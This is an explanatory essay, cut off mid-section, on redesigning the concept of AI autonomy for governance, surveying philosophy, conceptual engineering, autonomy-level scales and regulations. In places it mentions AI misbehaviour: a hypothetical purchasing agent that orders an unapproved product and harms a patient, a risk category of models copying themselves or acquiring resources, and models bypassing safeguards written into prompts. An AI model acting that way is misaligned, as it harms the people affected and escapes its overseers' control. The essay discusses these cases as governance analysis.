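# Should the Concept of AI Autonomy Be Redesigned for Safety Governance?

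## What autonomy means for people and machines, and how concepts are redesigned

Autonomy means self-government, from the Greek *autos* ("self") and *nomos* ("law"). Political writers apply the word to peoples who make their own laws, philosophers to persons who direct their own lives, and engineers to machines that do a job without an operator at the controls. Laws, technical standards and company safety policies now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), often in rules about who must supervise a system or who should pay when it does damage.

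In those rules, "autonomy" can mean several things. Someone could call a system autonomous because it works for hours without supervision, has permission to spend money, or chooses its own goals. Some people also mean that the system itself is accountable for what it does. According to *Autonomy*, an introductory guide from the University of Queensland's law school, participants in regulatory debates misunderstand each other because they have different meanings in mind.

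Those who want to reform the concept of autonomy disagree about how to do it. One proposal is to keep the word and define it as a scale, and another is to stop applying it to machines. A third is to split autonomy into several concepts with separate names, and a fourth is to leave the general concept alone and define narrower terms more precisely within particular rules. Judging between these proposals requires some knowledge of the philosophy of autonomy and of conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing concepts and deliberately improving them.

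### Autonomy in people

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant put autonomy at the heart of moral theory. He held, partly following Rousseau, that people can be bound by laws and still be free if those laws are in some sense of their own making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares an autonomous person to an autonomous state. A state is autonomous when its laws express the will of its citizens, for instance through a vote, but not when an occupying foreign power imposes them. Similarly, a person is autonomous when the principles they live by get their authority from their own will. Kant's version of this self-legislation requires people to set aside motives that a rational being might or might not have, such as self-interest, and to act on principles that could hold as laws for everyone.

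Later philosophers mostly wanted a concept less closely tied to morality. Personal autonomy, as John Christman explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), can concern any part of a person's life. Accounts of it usually require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. It is hard to say what makes a desire one's own. Harry Frankfurt's influential answer is that the person must want that desire to move them, so an addict who gives in to a craving they would rather resist is not self-governing. Critics reply that manipulation can corrupt this higher-order wish too, and that checking it against a still higher wish starts a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Frankfurt with others who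 look for harmony between an agent's motives and point of view, and describes three rival families. The first requires the agent's motives to respond to a wide enough range of reasons. The second requires the agent to be able to revise those motives by their own reasoning. The third, incompatibilism, holds that nobody governs themselves if causes outside their control fully explain what they do.

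When designing rules, how people use the concept of autonomy matters more than which account of it is right. Christman reports Joel Feinberg's list of four meanings: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal to aim at, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. Christman also argues that basic autonomy must be modest enough for most adults to have it, because other things depend on it, including protection against paternalism and, on some views, moral and legal responsibility. Calling adults autonomous therefore usually gives other people a reason to stay out of their decisions, and often a reason to hold them accountable for those decisions.

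### Autonomy in machines

Engineers mean much less by autonomy. The University of Queensland guide describes an autonomous system as one that senses its surroundings and acts to achieve certain goals without needing real-time interaction with a human operator. Designers and operators still set the goals. This kind of autonomy is a relation between a system and its operator, so a list of technical features cannot establish it. It also applies to tasks rather than whole machines. A simple autopilot, for example, holds an aircraft's course and altitude by itself, while people still handle take-off and refuelling.

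Engineering autonomy comes in degrees, and the guide describes two ways to measure it. The first is to count how often a person has to step in. The second is to look at how high-level the person's instructions are. An aircraft that a pilot can simply tell to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane is more autonomous than one that needs coordinates, altitudes and speeds. The two measures can give different results. An aircraft that needs every coordinate in advance, then flies for nine hours without intervention, has high autonomy by the first measure and low autonomy by the second.

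Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, worry about applying the human word "autonomy" to machines. "Autonomous" describes how a robot works as a tool, but it has normative force when applied to a person, because it bears on how others ought to treat that person. Speakers who use one word for both may move from the description to the norm without noticing, and end up assigning human values or responsibility to equipment. The descriptive sense can still cover a robot that finds its own aims. Funk and Coeckelbergh imagine a social robot that detects that its owner keeps forgetting the house key and starts memory games without being asked. Nobody specified that aim, but they still class the robot as only "semi-autonomous" because people continue to monitor it and can intervene.

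*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) shows most clearly how the engineering and philosophical meanings of autonomy differ. Totschnig observes that in AI and robotics, an autonomous agent has a set purpose and works out for itself how to achieve it in the situations it meets. A self-driving car chooses when to brake, but people gave it the purpose of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another. In philosophy, the word usually implies that the agent chooses its own purpose. Totschnig finds the engineering notion "oddly weak" by comparison.

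Totschnig thinks machines could one day have the stronger kind of autonomy. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI have held that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because doing so would make achieving that goal less likely. Totschnig replies that an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, which can change. For example, an extremely powerful system with the goal of making paper clips would have to decide whether a piece of bent wire still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. Its makers could not predict the answer. Totschnig argues that such reinterpretation amounts, for all practical purposes, to the agent determining its own goal.

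That argument concerns what is possible in principle for a general intelligence. Applied to every loose reading of an instruction, it would wrongly imply that using discretion means adopting a new goal. A clerk who is told to buy "the usual gloves" and comes back with a different brand has used some discretion, perhaps badly, but nobody would say the clerk had adopted a new purpose. It helps to have one term for filling in the details of a goal that somebody else set and another for setting the goal.

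Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, makes a similar division between a superintelligent machine whose self-generated goals diverge from human ones, at one extreme, and much milder cases such as weapons, vehicles and medical assistants to which people hand over significant control in some domain. Wheeler suggests that the milder cases are arguably the more pressing concern. Even the more demanding kind of autonomy can come in degrees. Wheeler builds on an analysis by Margaret Boden, in which an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that drive its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose without outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent would also have to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience.

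### Six properties and a hospital

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A hospital deploys an AI agent to handle purchasing. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as using software tools, rather than only answering questions. This one may place orders of up to 5,000 euros without approval. It places 400 orders a month, and staff check 20 of them. One night it substitutes an unapproved product, and a patient suffers harm.

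Was the agent autonomous? That depends on which of at least six properties the questioner has in mind.

| Property | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | How far a system works without a person's involvement while it carries out a task | Staff check one order in twenty and leave 380 a month unchecked |
| Delegated authority | What a system may do without asking for approval | Orders of up to 5,000 euros |
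| Goal latitude | How much of the goal, and of the ways to reach it, the system has to fill in | In practice, enough for it to swap one product for another |
| Responsiveness to correction | Whether a system stops or changes course when the people responsible for it tell it to | Unknown: the facts do not include an attempt to stop it |
| Capability | What a system is able to do, whatever its permissions | It was able to order a product that nobody had approved |
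| Self-legislation | Setting the principles or ends that one acts on | None: the hospital chose the purpose |

The Queensland guide's two measures correspond roughly to operational independence (how often a person steps in) and goal latitude (how high-level the instructions are). Neither measures capability. If the hospital lowered the spending limit to 500 euros, the agent would have less delegated authority but the same abilities. If staff checked 200 orders a month instead of 20, its operational independence would fall while its spending limit stayed the same. A spending limit also does not determine which products the agent may buy, so an agent with little authority over money can still have wide latitude in choosing products.

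The properties sometimes depend on one another. An agent that halts as soon as a nurse tells it to is highly responsive to correction, but nobody will tell it to halt at three in the morning if nobody is checking its orders. So a hospital that had tested the off switch and found it worked perfectly would still know very little about how safe that night was.

### How philosophers redesign concepts

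*Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder, 2023) introduces the subject with a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. One could take this as a claim about what the concept of war already covers, or about what war really is. The conceptual engineer takes it as a proposal about which concept people should have, even if it differs from their current one. Disputes about AI are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who insists that the purchasing agent "isn't really autonomous" may be describing how people use the word or recommending a different use. Evidence that people use the word differently would refute the description, but not necessarily the recommendation.

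The best-known ancestor of this approach is explication, the twentieth-century philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* uses "planet" as a simple example. Astronomers had been finding objects similar to the nine known planets but had no binding definition for deciding which ones counted as planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

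The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, sets out his criteria for a replacement concept. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to preserve the intended uses, more exact, and fruitful for theory. Among candidates that meet these criteria, the simplest is best. All of these are matters of degree, and Carnap accepted considerable departures from the old usage where they were useful. On this approach, a replacement can be better or worse for a purpose, but no single replacement is the correct one. P. F. Strawson objected that the method changes the subject instead of solving the original problem.

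The astronomers changed the concept of a planet but kept the word. They could instead have left "planet" as it was and coined a term for the eight bodies that passed the new test. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, distinguishes these approaches as same-word and different-word engineering. Chalmers thinks the choice makes no difference to theory in principle, since anything one can say with one approach one can also say with the other. In practice it matters a lot, because old words come with associations and social roles. For example, a law that offers same-sex couples a "civil union" may reproduce some of the roles of marriage without the standing of the word "marriage".

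Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, points out that giving an old word a new meaning invites confusion while some people still use it in the old sense, but that people may easily miss that a brand-new word is meant to replace something. Another difficulty, known as the implementation problem, is getting anyone to adopt the new meaning and reason with it. Chalmers thinks designing a concept is fairly easy but changing how a community talks is very hard, though somewhat less so with a new word or a prefix. The dispute over "autonomous" is about the word's associations, including the respect and accountability that come with it when it describes an adult. A regulator may want neither for a purchasing agent.

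Four options follow for autonomy. The first is to revise the concept, keeping the word but improving what it stands for. Carnap noticed that scientific concepts often develop from a yes-or-no form ("warm") through a comparative one ("warmer than") to a number (a temperature in degrees). Defining autonomy by levels would move it part of the way from a yes-or-no concept to a numerical one.

A regulator could also replace the concept, at least for machines. Koch notes that one can eliminate a concept from a single field without eliminating it everywhere. Medical ethicists could still speak of patients' autonomy while regulators called the hospital's software "automated", "unsupervised", or another term that suited the rule.

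Splitting a concept has often worked well in philosophy. Ned Block divided consciousness into several strands, among them access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness, and gave each its own label. Carnap distinguished two senses in which evidence E might confirm a hypothesis H. In the first, H is probable given E, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold. In the second, E makes H more probable than it was before, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1 per cent to 10 per cent confirms it in the second sense but, on any ordinary threshold, not in the first. The distinction solved a problem. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation together implied that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap traced this absurd result to assumptions that were about different relations. The case for splitting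 autonomy would be stronger if using a single word for it caused a similar error that separate words would remove.

The last option is to leave the general concept alone. Chalmers expects most important words to have several useful concepts associated with them, and often sees no need to discard the old concept when a new one is introduced. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, goes further and argues that generic concepts, which serve many purposes in many settings, are harder to design deliberately than specific concepts, which are made for a defined purpose in one setting.

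Whichever option is in play, somebody has to say what is wrong with the present concept and what would count as an improvement. Van de Poel draws a procedure for this from published case studies, in the form of four questions:

1. What is the current or dominant conception of the concept?
2. What functions does it serve, or what functions do people want it to serve?
3. Where is it failing to serve them?
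4. What new conception would serve them better?

Van de Poel's worked example is control over self-driving cars, following an analysis by the philosopher Veluwenkamp. Under the current conception, operational control, a person controls an outcome if they can, or could, causally influence it. The concept's functions here are to reduce the risk people impose on others and to allow fitting judgments of responsibility. Veluwenkamp argues that a car designed around operational control does not serve those functions well enough. The proposed replacement is meaningful human control, which requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a suitable person. Van de Poel adds that people should then try out the new conception, see whether it serves its functions, and adjust it. Published cases usually omit this trial, so they show more about how to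 design a concept than about whether the design works.

The second question matters most. A concept's function is the purpose it serves for its users, and van de Poel holds that unless we state that function clearly, we have no standard for judging one conception better than another. Sometimes the function is clear from practice, and sometimes recovering it takes historical work. People may also decide that they want a concept to do something new.

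In the hospital, different people would answer that question differently. Suppose "autonomous" currently means "acts without approval" there. The head of purchasing wants the word to identify orders that somebody should review before they go through, so a definition based on the size of an order and how often orders are checked might work. The patient's lawyer wants to know who is responsible for the substitution. That depends partly on who left the agent free to swap products, and a score for how independently the agent works would not help establish who did.

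## What current AI rules use the word autonomy to do

Regulators and AI companies use "autonomy" for at least four purposes: to define which systems a set of rules covers, to decide how much supervision a system needs, to name a kind of danger, and to describe how much a developer lets its model decide. The word means something slightly different in each case, which causes problems only when someone applies a conclusion reached for one purpose to another.

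### Deciding what the rules cover

Several official definitions of AI follow the one in the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments, and adds that such systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act similarly covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses almost the same phrase in its AI Risk Management Framework, and adds that arrangements between people and AI "can span from fully autonomous to fully manual". NIST's framework is voluntary, so its definition only sets the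 scope of its advice, whereas the EU's definition determines whether the law applies.

"Varying levels" does not set a minimum. The European Commission interprets the phrase as requiring "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail this condition. A system whose user types in every input still passes, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. This interpretation makes the condition very easy to meet, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

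The hospital's purchasing agent would pass the test in Article 3(1) even if staff checked all 400 of its monthly orders instead of 20, because the agent would still put the orders together. The number of unchecked orders therefore doesn't affect whether the article covers the agent, although it matters a great deal to the hospital.

Lawyers have complained that the condition is too vague to be useful. Conventus Law's *EU*, a commentary from the law firm Linklaters, points out that most computer programs run without human intervention once written. Microsoft does not have to step in while a customer types in Word, for example. Autonomy is formally a necessary condition, but it excludes very little. Ordinary software falls outside the Act mostly because of the requirement that a system "infers" its outputs, which excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote. The European Commission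 also excludes some very simple forecasting, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, even though a program can do this unaided.

Definitions of AI agents often use the word autonomy too, although a condition that nearly every system meets cannot distinguish agents from other AI systems. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, compared definitions of agentic AI and found that all of them included "a level of autonomy to achieve a goal". The OECD has proposed sorting agentic systems by level of autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and impact, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

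These definitions differ on what an agent has autonomy over. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is about who does the work. They also quote Anthropic's description of systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, which is about who decides how to do the work. Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, goes further and describes agentic AI as able to formulate its own goals. A regulator who used Tallam's definition might exclude the hospital's agent, because the hospital set the agent's goal.

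### Supervision, danger and latitude

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now in version 1.5) gives some of the most detailed guidance on supervising agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published it as voluntary advice for organisations that deploy them. The framework separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. An agent that may read any file to diagnose a software fault, but may not change one, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that may browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step, has a larger action-space and less autonomy.

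IMDA's two terms are much clearer than "varying levels of autonomy", but each combines properties that can vary separately. Action-space covers delegated authority and capability, while autonomy covers goal latitude and operational independence. The hospital could therefore reduce its agent's autonomy by giving it stricter instructions about substitutes or by checking more of its orders. Stricter instructions might have prevented the harmful substitution without anyone checking the order.

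IMDA treats autonomy as one of several factors that make an agent more likely to go wrong, because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable. Other factors, such as whether anyone can undo the action, determine how much damage a mistake would do. IMDA says organisations should require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible payments or when an agent behaves unusually.

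In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos scored its IT support tickets on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos decides how much autonomy to grant after assessing the risk, whereas IMDA lists autonomy as a factor to consider during the assessment. A rule requiring stricter assessment of "highly autonomous" agents would have to specify whether that meant their independence before or after the company added its safeguards.

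Some policies on the most advanced models use the word autonomy to name a danger. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy on catastrophic risks, listed "model autonomy" as a risk category alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI was worried that a model might copy itself to other computers, improve itself or acquire resources. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI moved "long-range autonomy" to a list of areas needing more research.

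EU law uses autonomy in a related way. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a general-purpose model's level of autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated as a model with systemic risk. If it is, its provider has to assess and manage that risk. These uses mainly concern capability, which a lower spending limit would not change.

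Developers also use the word for the freedom they give a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and is used to train them. Anthropic aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust in it grows, but for now the first priority it lists is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. Increased autonomy is therefore a reward for good conduct in Anthropic's constitution, whereas OpenAI's 2023 risk categories treat it as a warning sign. If a company announced that its new model was "more autonomous", a regulator would need to ask which sense it meant.

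### A survey of eleven definitions

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that official definitions misdescribe how AI agents work and so lead regulators to regulate the wrong things. They consider this a more serious problem than ambiguity. For their analysis, they chose eleven documents that directly address how to define autonomous or agentic AI and are significant in their regulatory traditions.

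Osmond and Jego compared eleven documents with technical documentation from six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft, and identified four recurring failures. Four of the eleven were the AI Act, the OECD and G7 principles (counted together), NIST's framework and Singapore's 2020 general AI framework. Another four were guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the UK's Information Commissioner, and the governments of New Zealand and New South Wales. The last three were a European Commission report on the agentic AI landscape, an academic working paper on agents that follow treaties, and a Bank of Singapore press release.

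| Alleged failure | Example | Osmond and Jego's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide" | The model predicts text, so rules should target the code and permissions that turn text into actions |
| Architectural conflation | The EDPS reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents | A single model that uses tools in a repeating loop is already agentic |
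| Levels of autonomy | The AI Act and NIST refer to "varying levels of autonomy" | Acting in a loop differs in kind from answering once |
| Learning and memory | The Bank of Singapore credits its system with "memory and learning" | The model itself stays fixed, and the surrounding software feeds stored text back into it |

The objection about learning matters in practice because a regulator that believed an agent kept changing itself might demand repeated certification of a model that had not changed. It might also overlook the developer's choices about which stored text the model receives. The objection to architectural conflation is also convincing, because a single agent can buy the wrong product for the hospital.

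However, the sample does not support the survey's broadest conclusions. It includes a press release and a working paper, which are not regulation. Osmond and Jego themselves say that four of the other items (the AI Act, the OECD and G7 principles, NIST's framework and Singapore's 2020 framework) do not define agentic AI. The survey was also out of date on Singapore, whose government had announced a framework for agents on 22 January 2026, more than two months before the date on the paper (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). That framework focuses on tools, permissions and access controls, which is largely what Osmond and Jego want regulators to do.

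Their own definition has some of the faults they find in others. They define an agentic system as "an autonomous computational system" that works towards set goals by "autonomously perceiving context", planning, and acting in several steps with "minimal human intervention". This definition uses the disputed word twice without explaining it. "Perceiving" and "planning" are also mental terms of the kind they object to elsewhere, and "minimal" is a matter of degree. These faults don't refute their technical points, but they do suggest that replacing the word takes more than knowing how agents work.

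Osmond and Jego are also inconsistent about what restrains an agent. In criticising the UK guidance, they write that an agent is "strictly bound" by its tools and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. But they dismiss the working paper's proposal that a model check its own actions against a treaty as "merely advanced prompt engineering". Their second position is right, since IMDA warns that a model may bypass or "forget" safeguards in a prompt, and recommends controls that make a forbidden tool unavailable. If the hospital's agent had no access to unapproved products in the ordering system, it could not have bought one, whatever its instructions said and whether or not anyone called it autonomous.

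### When a vague definition does no harm

A broad definition can work well if other provisions limit which systems face requirements. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the AI Act, even though they meet its definition. Most of the Act's obligations apply to "high-risk" systems (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system must first qualify under Article 3(1), and its classification then depends on its intended purpose. So the hospital's agent would not become high-risk merely because nobody checks its orders at night. The commentary in Conventus Law similarly concludes that, outside the Act's narrow regulated categories, the question of what counts as an AI system is "largely academic".

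Osmond and Jego would reply that "intended purpose" suits agents badly, because nobody can predict every step an agent will take towards its goal. A better definition of autonomy would not remove this difficulty. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems partly address it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats several systems that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, including when they are agents coordinating linked actions. That makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. But the requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so nobody yet knows how well they will make up for the broad definition.

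This defence works for scope, but not for the other uses. If autonomy can determine whether a model is designated a systemic risk, two officials who understand the word differently may reach different decisions about the same model. The European Commission also calls the level of autonomy "an important consideration" for providers when they design the human oversight that Article 14 requires for high-risk systems. One provider might measure that level by how rarely people step in, and so add more checks on orders. Another might measure it by how freely the agent plans, and so restrict which products it can choose. Both would have followed the guidance, but their hospitals would be protected differently against ordering the wrong product.

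### Four tests for a governance concept

Whether the vagueness of "autonomy" is a defect therefore depends on how much a rule relies on it. Four tests help judge a concept that a rule relies on heavily.

1. **An outsider can check whether it applies.** An auditor can count the orders that nobody reviewed, or look up which tools an agent has access to. It is much harder to establish how far an agent "uses its own judgment".
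2. **It separates cases that call for different duties.** Article 3(1) covers both an email spam filter and a purchasing agent. That is acceptable for a law's outer boundary, but it does not help anyone decide which of the two needs a person to approve its actions.
3. **It is hard to game.** If only orders above 5,000 euros need approval, an order for 8,000 euros can become two orders for 4,000. Requiring a person to approve every order has a different weakness, because a tired reviewer may approve everything. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may be a sign of this.
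4. **It does not suggest that the machine is answerable.** A company might like its software to seem responsible for its own actions, as an autonomous adult is. California has already barred one version of this argument in a law known as AB 316.

A concept can pass some of these tests and fail others. A spending limit is easy to check, but an agent can stay within it and still buy the wrong product. The agent's freedom to choose substitutes is much closer to what went wrong in the hospital, but harder for an inspector to measure.

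## Keep the word and define it as a scale

The least disruptive reform would keep the word "autonomy" and give it a single definition as a scale. European and US documents already refer to "varying levels of autonomy" without listing any levels, so officials could keep those definitions and publish a scale alongside them. This would also avoid part of the implementation problem, because nobody would have to learn a new word.

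A scale would let regulators set stricter requirements for some agents than for others. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that rules without gradations risk holding very different agents to the same standard, which either burdens harmless agents or leaves dangerous ones without enough oversight. An agent that only follows a fixed workflow may need little supervision, while one that acts independently may need stricter safety checks and monitoring.

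The best argument for a scale is that somebody chooses how much an agent does alone. The hospital decided that its purchasing agent could place orders of up to 5,000 euros without approval. If an autonomy level records a choice like that, an inspector can ask the hospital why it made the choice and whether it kept to it, without having to work out whether the software has purposes of its own.

### Five levels based on the user's role

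*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. This separates autonomy from capability and from what the paper calls agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A weak agent doing a simple task can therefore have more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every action. The paper's scale has five levels, each of which gives the user a different role.

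| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the agent must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help with particular steps | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits what the agent produces, and can take over at any point | A way to hand control back and forth, and a shared view of progress |
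| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, expertise and preferences while the agent does most of the planning and work | A way to give detailed feedback, not just a yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions, supplies passwords, and helps when the agent is stuck | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

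Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single agent that is asked to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release. The request, model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. At Level 1, the user looks for reports while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. At Level 2, the user might give the reading to the agent but do the data analysis themselves. At Level 3, the agent writes the plan, and the user can ask for changes but cannot edit it directly. At Level 4, the agent shows the user its plan without asking for comments, and interrupts only for things like a login or approval of the report's format. At Level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user cannot redirect the agent while it works.

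They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps. They suggest exceptions for agents in closed simulations and for tasks so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse.

To use the definition in a rule about human oversight, regulators would have to change "user" to "person", because Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI system. If the hospital had a second AI approve every large order, the purchasing agent could count as Level 4 even though no person had looked at the orders.

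### Certificates for autonomy levels

Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels in "autonomy certificates". A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its operating environment. A third party would issue the certificate, and could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, an AI evaluation nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

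To get a certificate, a developer would give the issuer a working agent to test and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which developers argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the hospital would probably have to renew it after connecting its agent to another supplier's ordering system.

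The certificates could help developers decide what to test, such as long-term planning in a Level 4 agent or the timing of requests for feedback in a Level 3 agent. They could also help people combine agents from different companies. A group of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit. Feng and colleagues also hope to improve AI companies' safety policies, some of which set risk thresholds by whether a model can complete a dangerous task alone. Such a threshold could miss a Level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to start earning its own revenue, even though that agent is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that needs no approval.

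The proposed test for assigning levels is the weak point. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. If it doesn't, a standby user gives it help typical of Level 4, then Level 3, and so on until it succeeds, and the least help it needed determines its level.

This mostly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A purchasing agent that never consults anyone and often buys the wrong product would fail the tasks alone and pass only with a lot of help. It would therefore get a low autonomy level, even though its developers designed it to work without any help. Giving it a better model would raise its level without changing its design. A better test would check whether the agent waits when it needs approval and nobody answers.

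### Where the hospital's agent falls

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapt their scale from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The "principal" in their descriptions is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group.

| Grade | Description |
|---|---|
| A.0 No autonomy | The system depends entirely on the principal and can act only as the principal dictates |
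| A.1 Restricted | It can do a single automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight |
| A.2 Partial | It can do a range of automated tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | It can do most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions |
| A.4 High | It can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold |
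| A.5 Full | It can do all tasks without oversight or control |

Like Feng and colleagues, they are wary of full autonomy, the top of their scale. They consider it a desirable goal only if the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited, and it is robustly aligned with what people want.

The two scales can disagree because one is about what an agent can do and the other is about how its developers involve the user. Lassiter and Bent make a similar distinction, describing Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels as based on the agent's task performance and Feng and colleagues' levels as based on the user's role. Suppose the hospital bought an agent that could handle every order well but required a person to choose each product with it. Feng and colleagues' scale would give it a low level, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's would put it at the top if "can do all tasks without oversight"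 is read literally.

The actual purchasing agent is hard to place on either scale. Staff must approve orders above 5,000 euros, which makes them approvers and the agent Level 4. Smaller orders need no approval. If staff look at 20 of the 400 monthly orders after the agent has placed them, they are more like the observers of Level 5. But users of a Level 5 agent have no control except an off switch, so that level doesn't fit if staff can cancel the orders they check. On the other scale, the agent is A.3 if approving a large order counts as a "critical" decision, or A.4 if small orders count as the "circumstances" in which it works alone.

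The order that harmed the patient doesn't settle the question either. A Level 4 agent asks for help when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve. If the usual product was out of stock, the agent resolved that obstacle by buying something else.

Neither scale specifies how much checking would change an agent's level. If staff checked 200 orders a month instead of 20, the agent's level would not clearly drop on either scale. Other proposals come closer to counting the checks. *Recursive Governance* (2026) presents a five-point scale for agents in which 1 means a person approves every action, 3 means a person reviews summaries of the logs every day, and 5 means nobody reviews individual actions. The hospital's agent seems to fall between 3 and 5.

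*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific research, adds a ratio that can distinguish systems on the same level. It divides the number of mandatory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions. If the hospital's 20 orders cannot go out until someone has checked them, the ratio is 20/400, or 5 per cent. If staff check them afterwards, there are no checkpoints and the ratio is zero. The ratio also depends on what counts as a decision. If choosing the product, the supplier and the quantity are three separate decisions, the 400 orders contain 1,200 decisions and the ratio falls below 2 per cent. A regulator could settle these questions, but it would have to do so explicitly.

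### Attempts to measure autonomy

A law would also have to specify which scale it uses. An appendix to *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares five existing sets of levels. On the scale for cars, Level 4 means that a car can deal with its own failures. On a scale of human oversight, it means that an AI acts first and then informs a person. On a scale drawn from METR's evaluations, it means that a model can complete tasks that take a day. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) similarly defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex task at which it succeeds often enough, which is a measure of capability.

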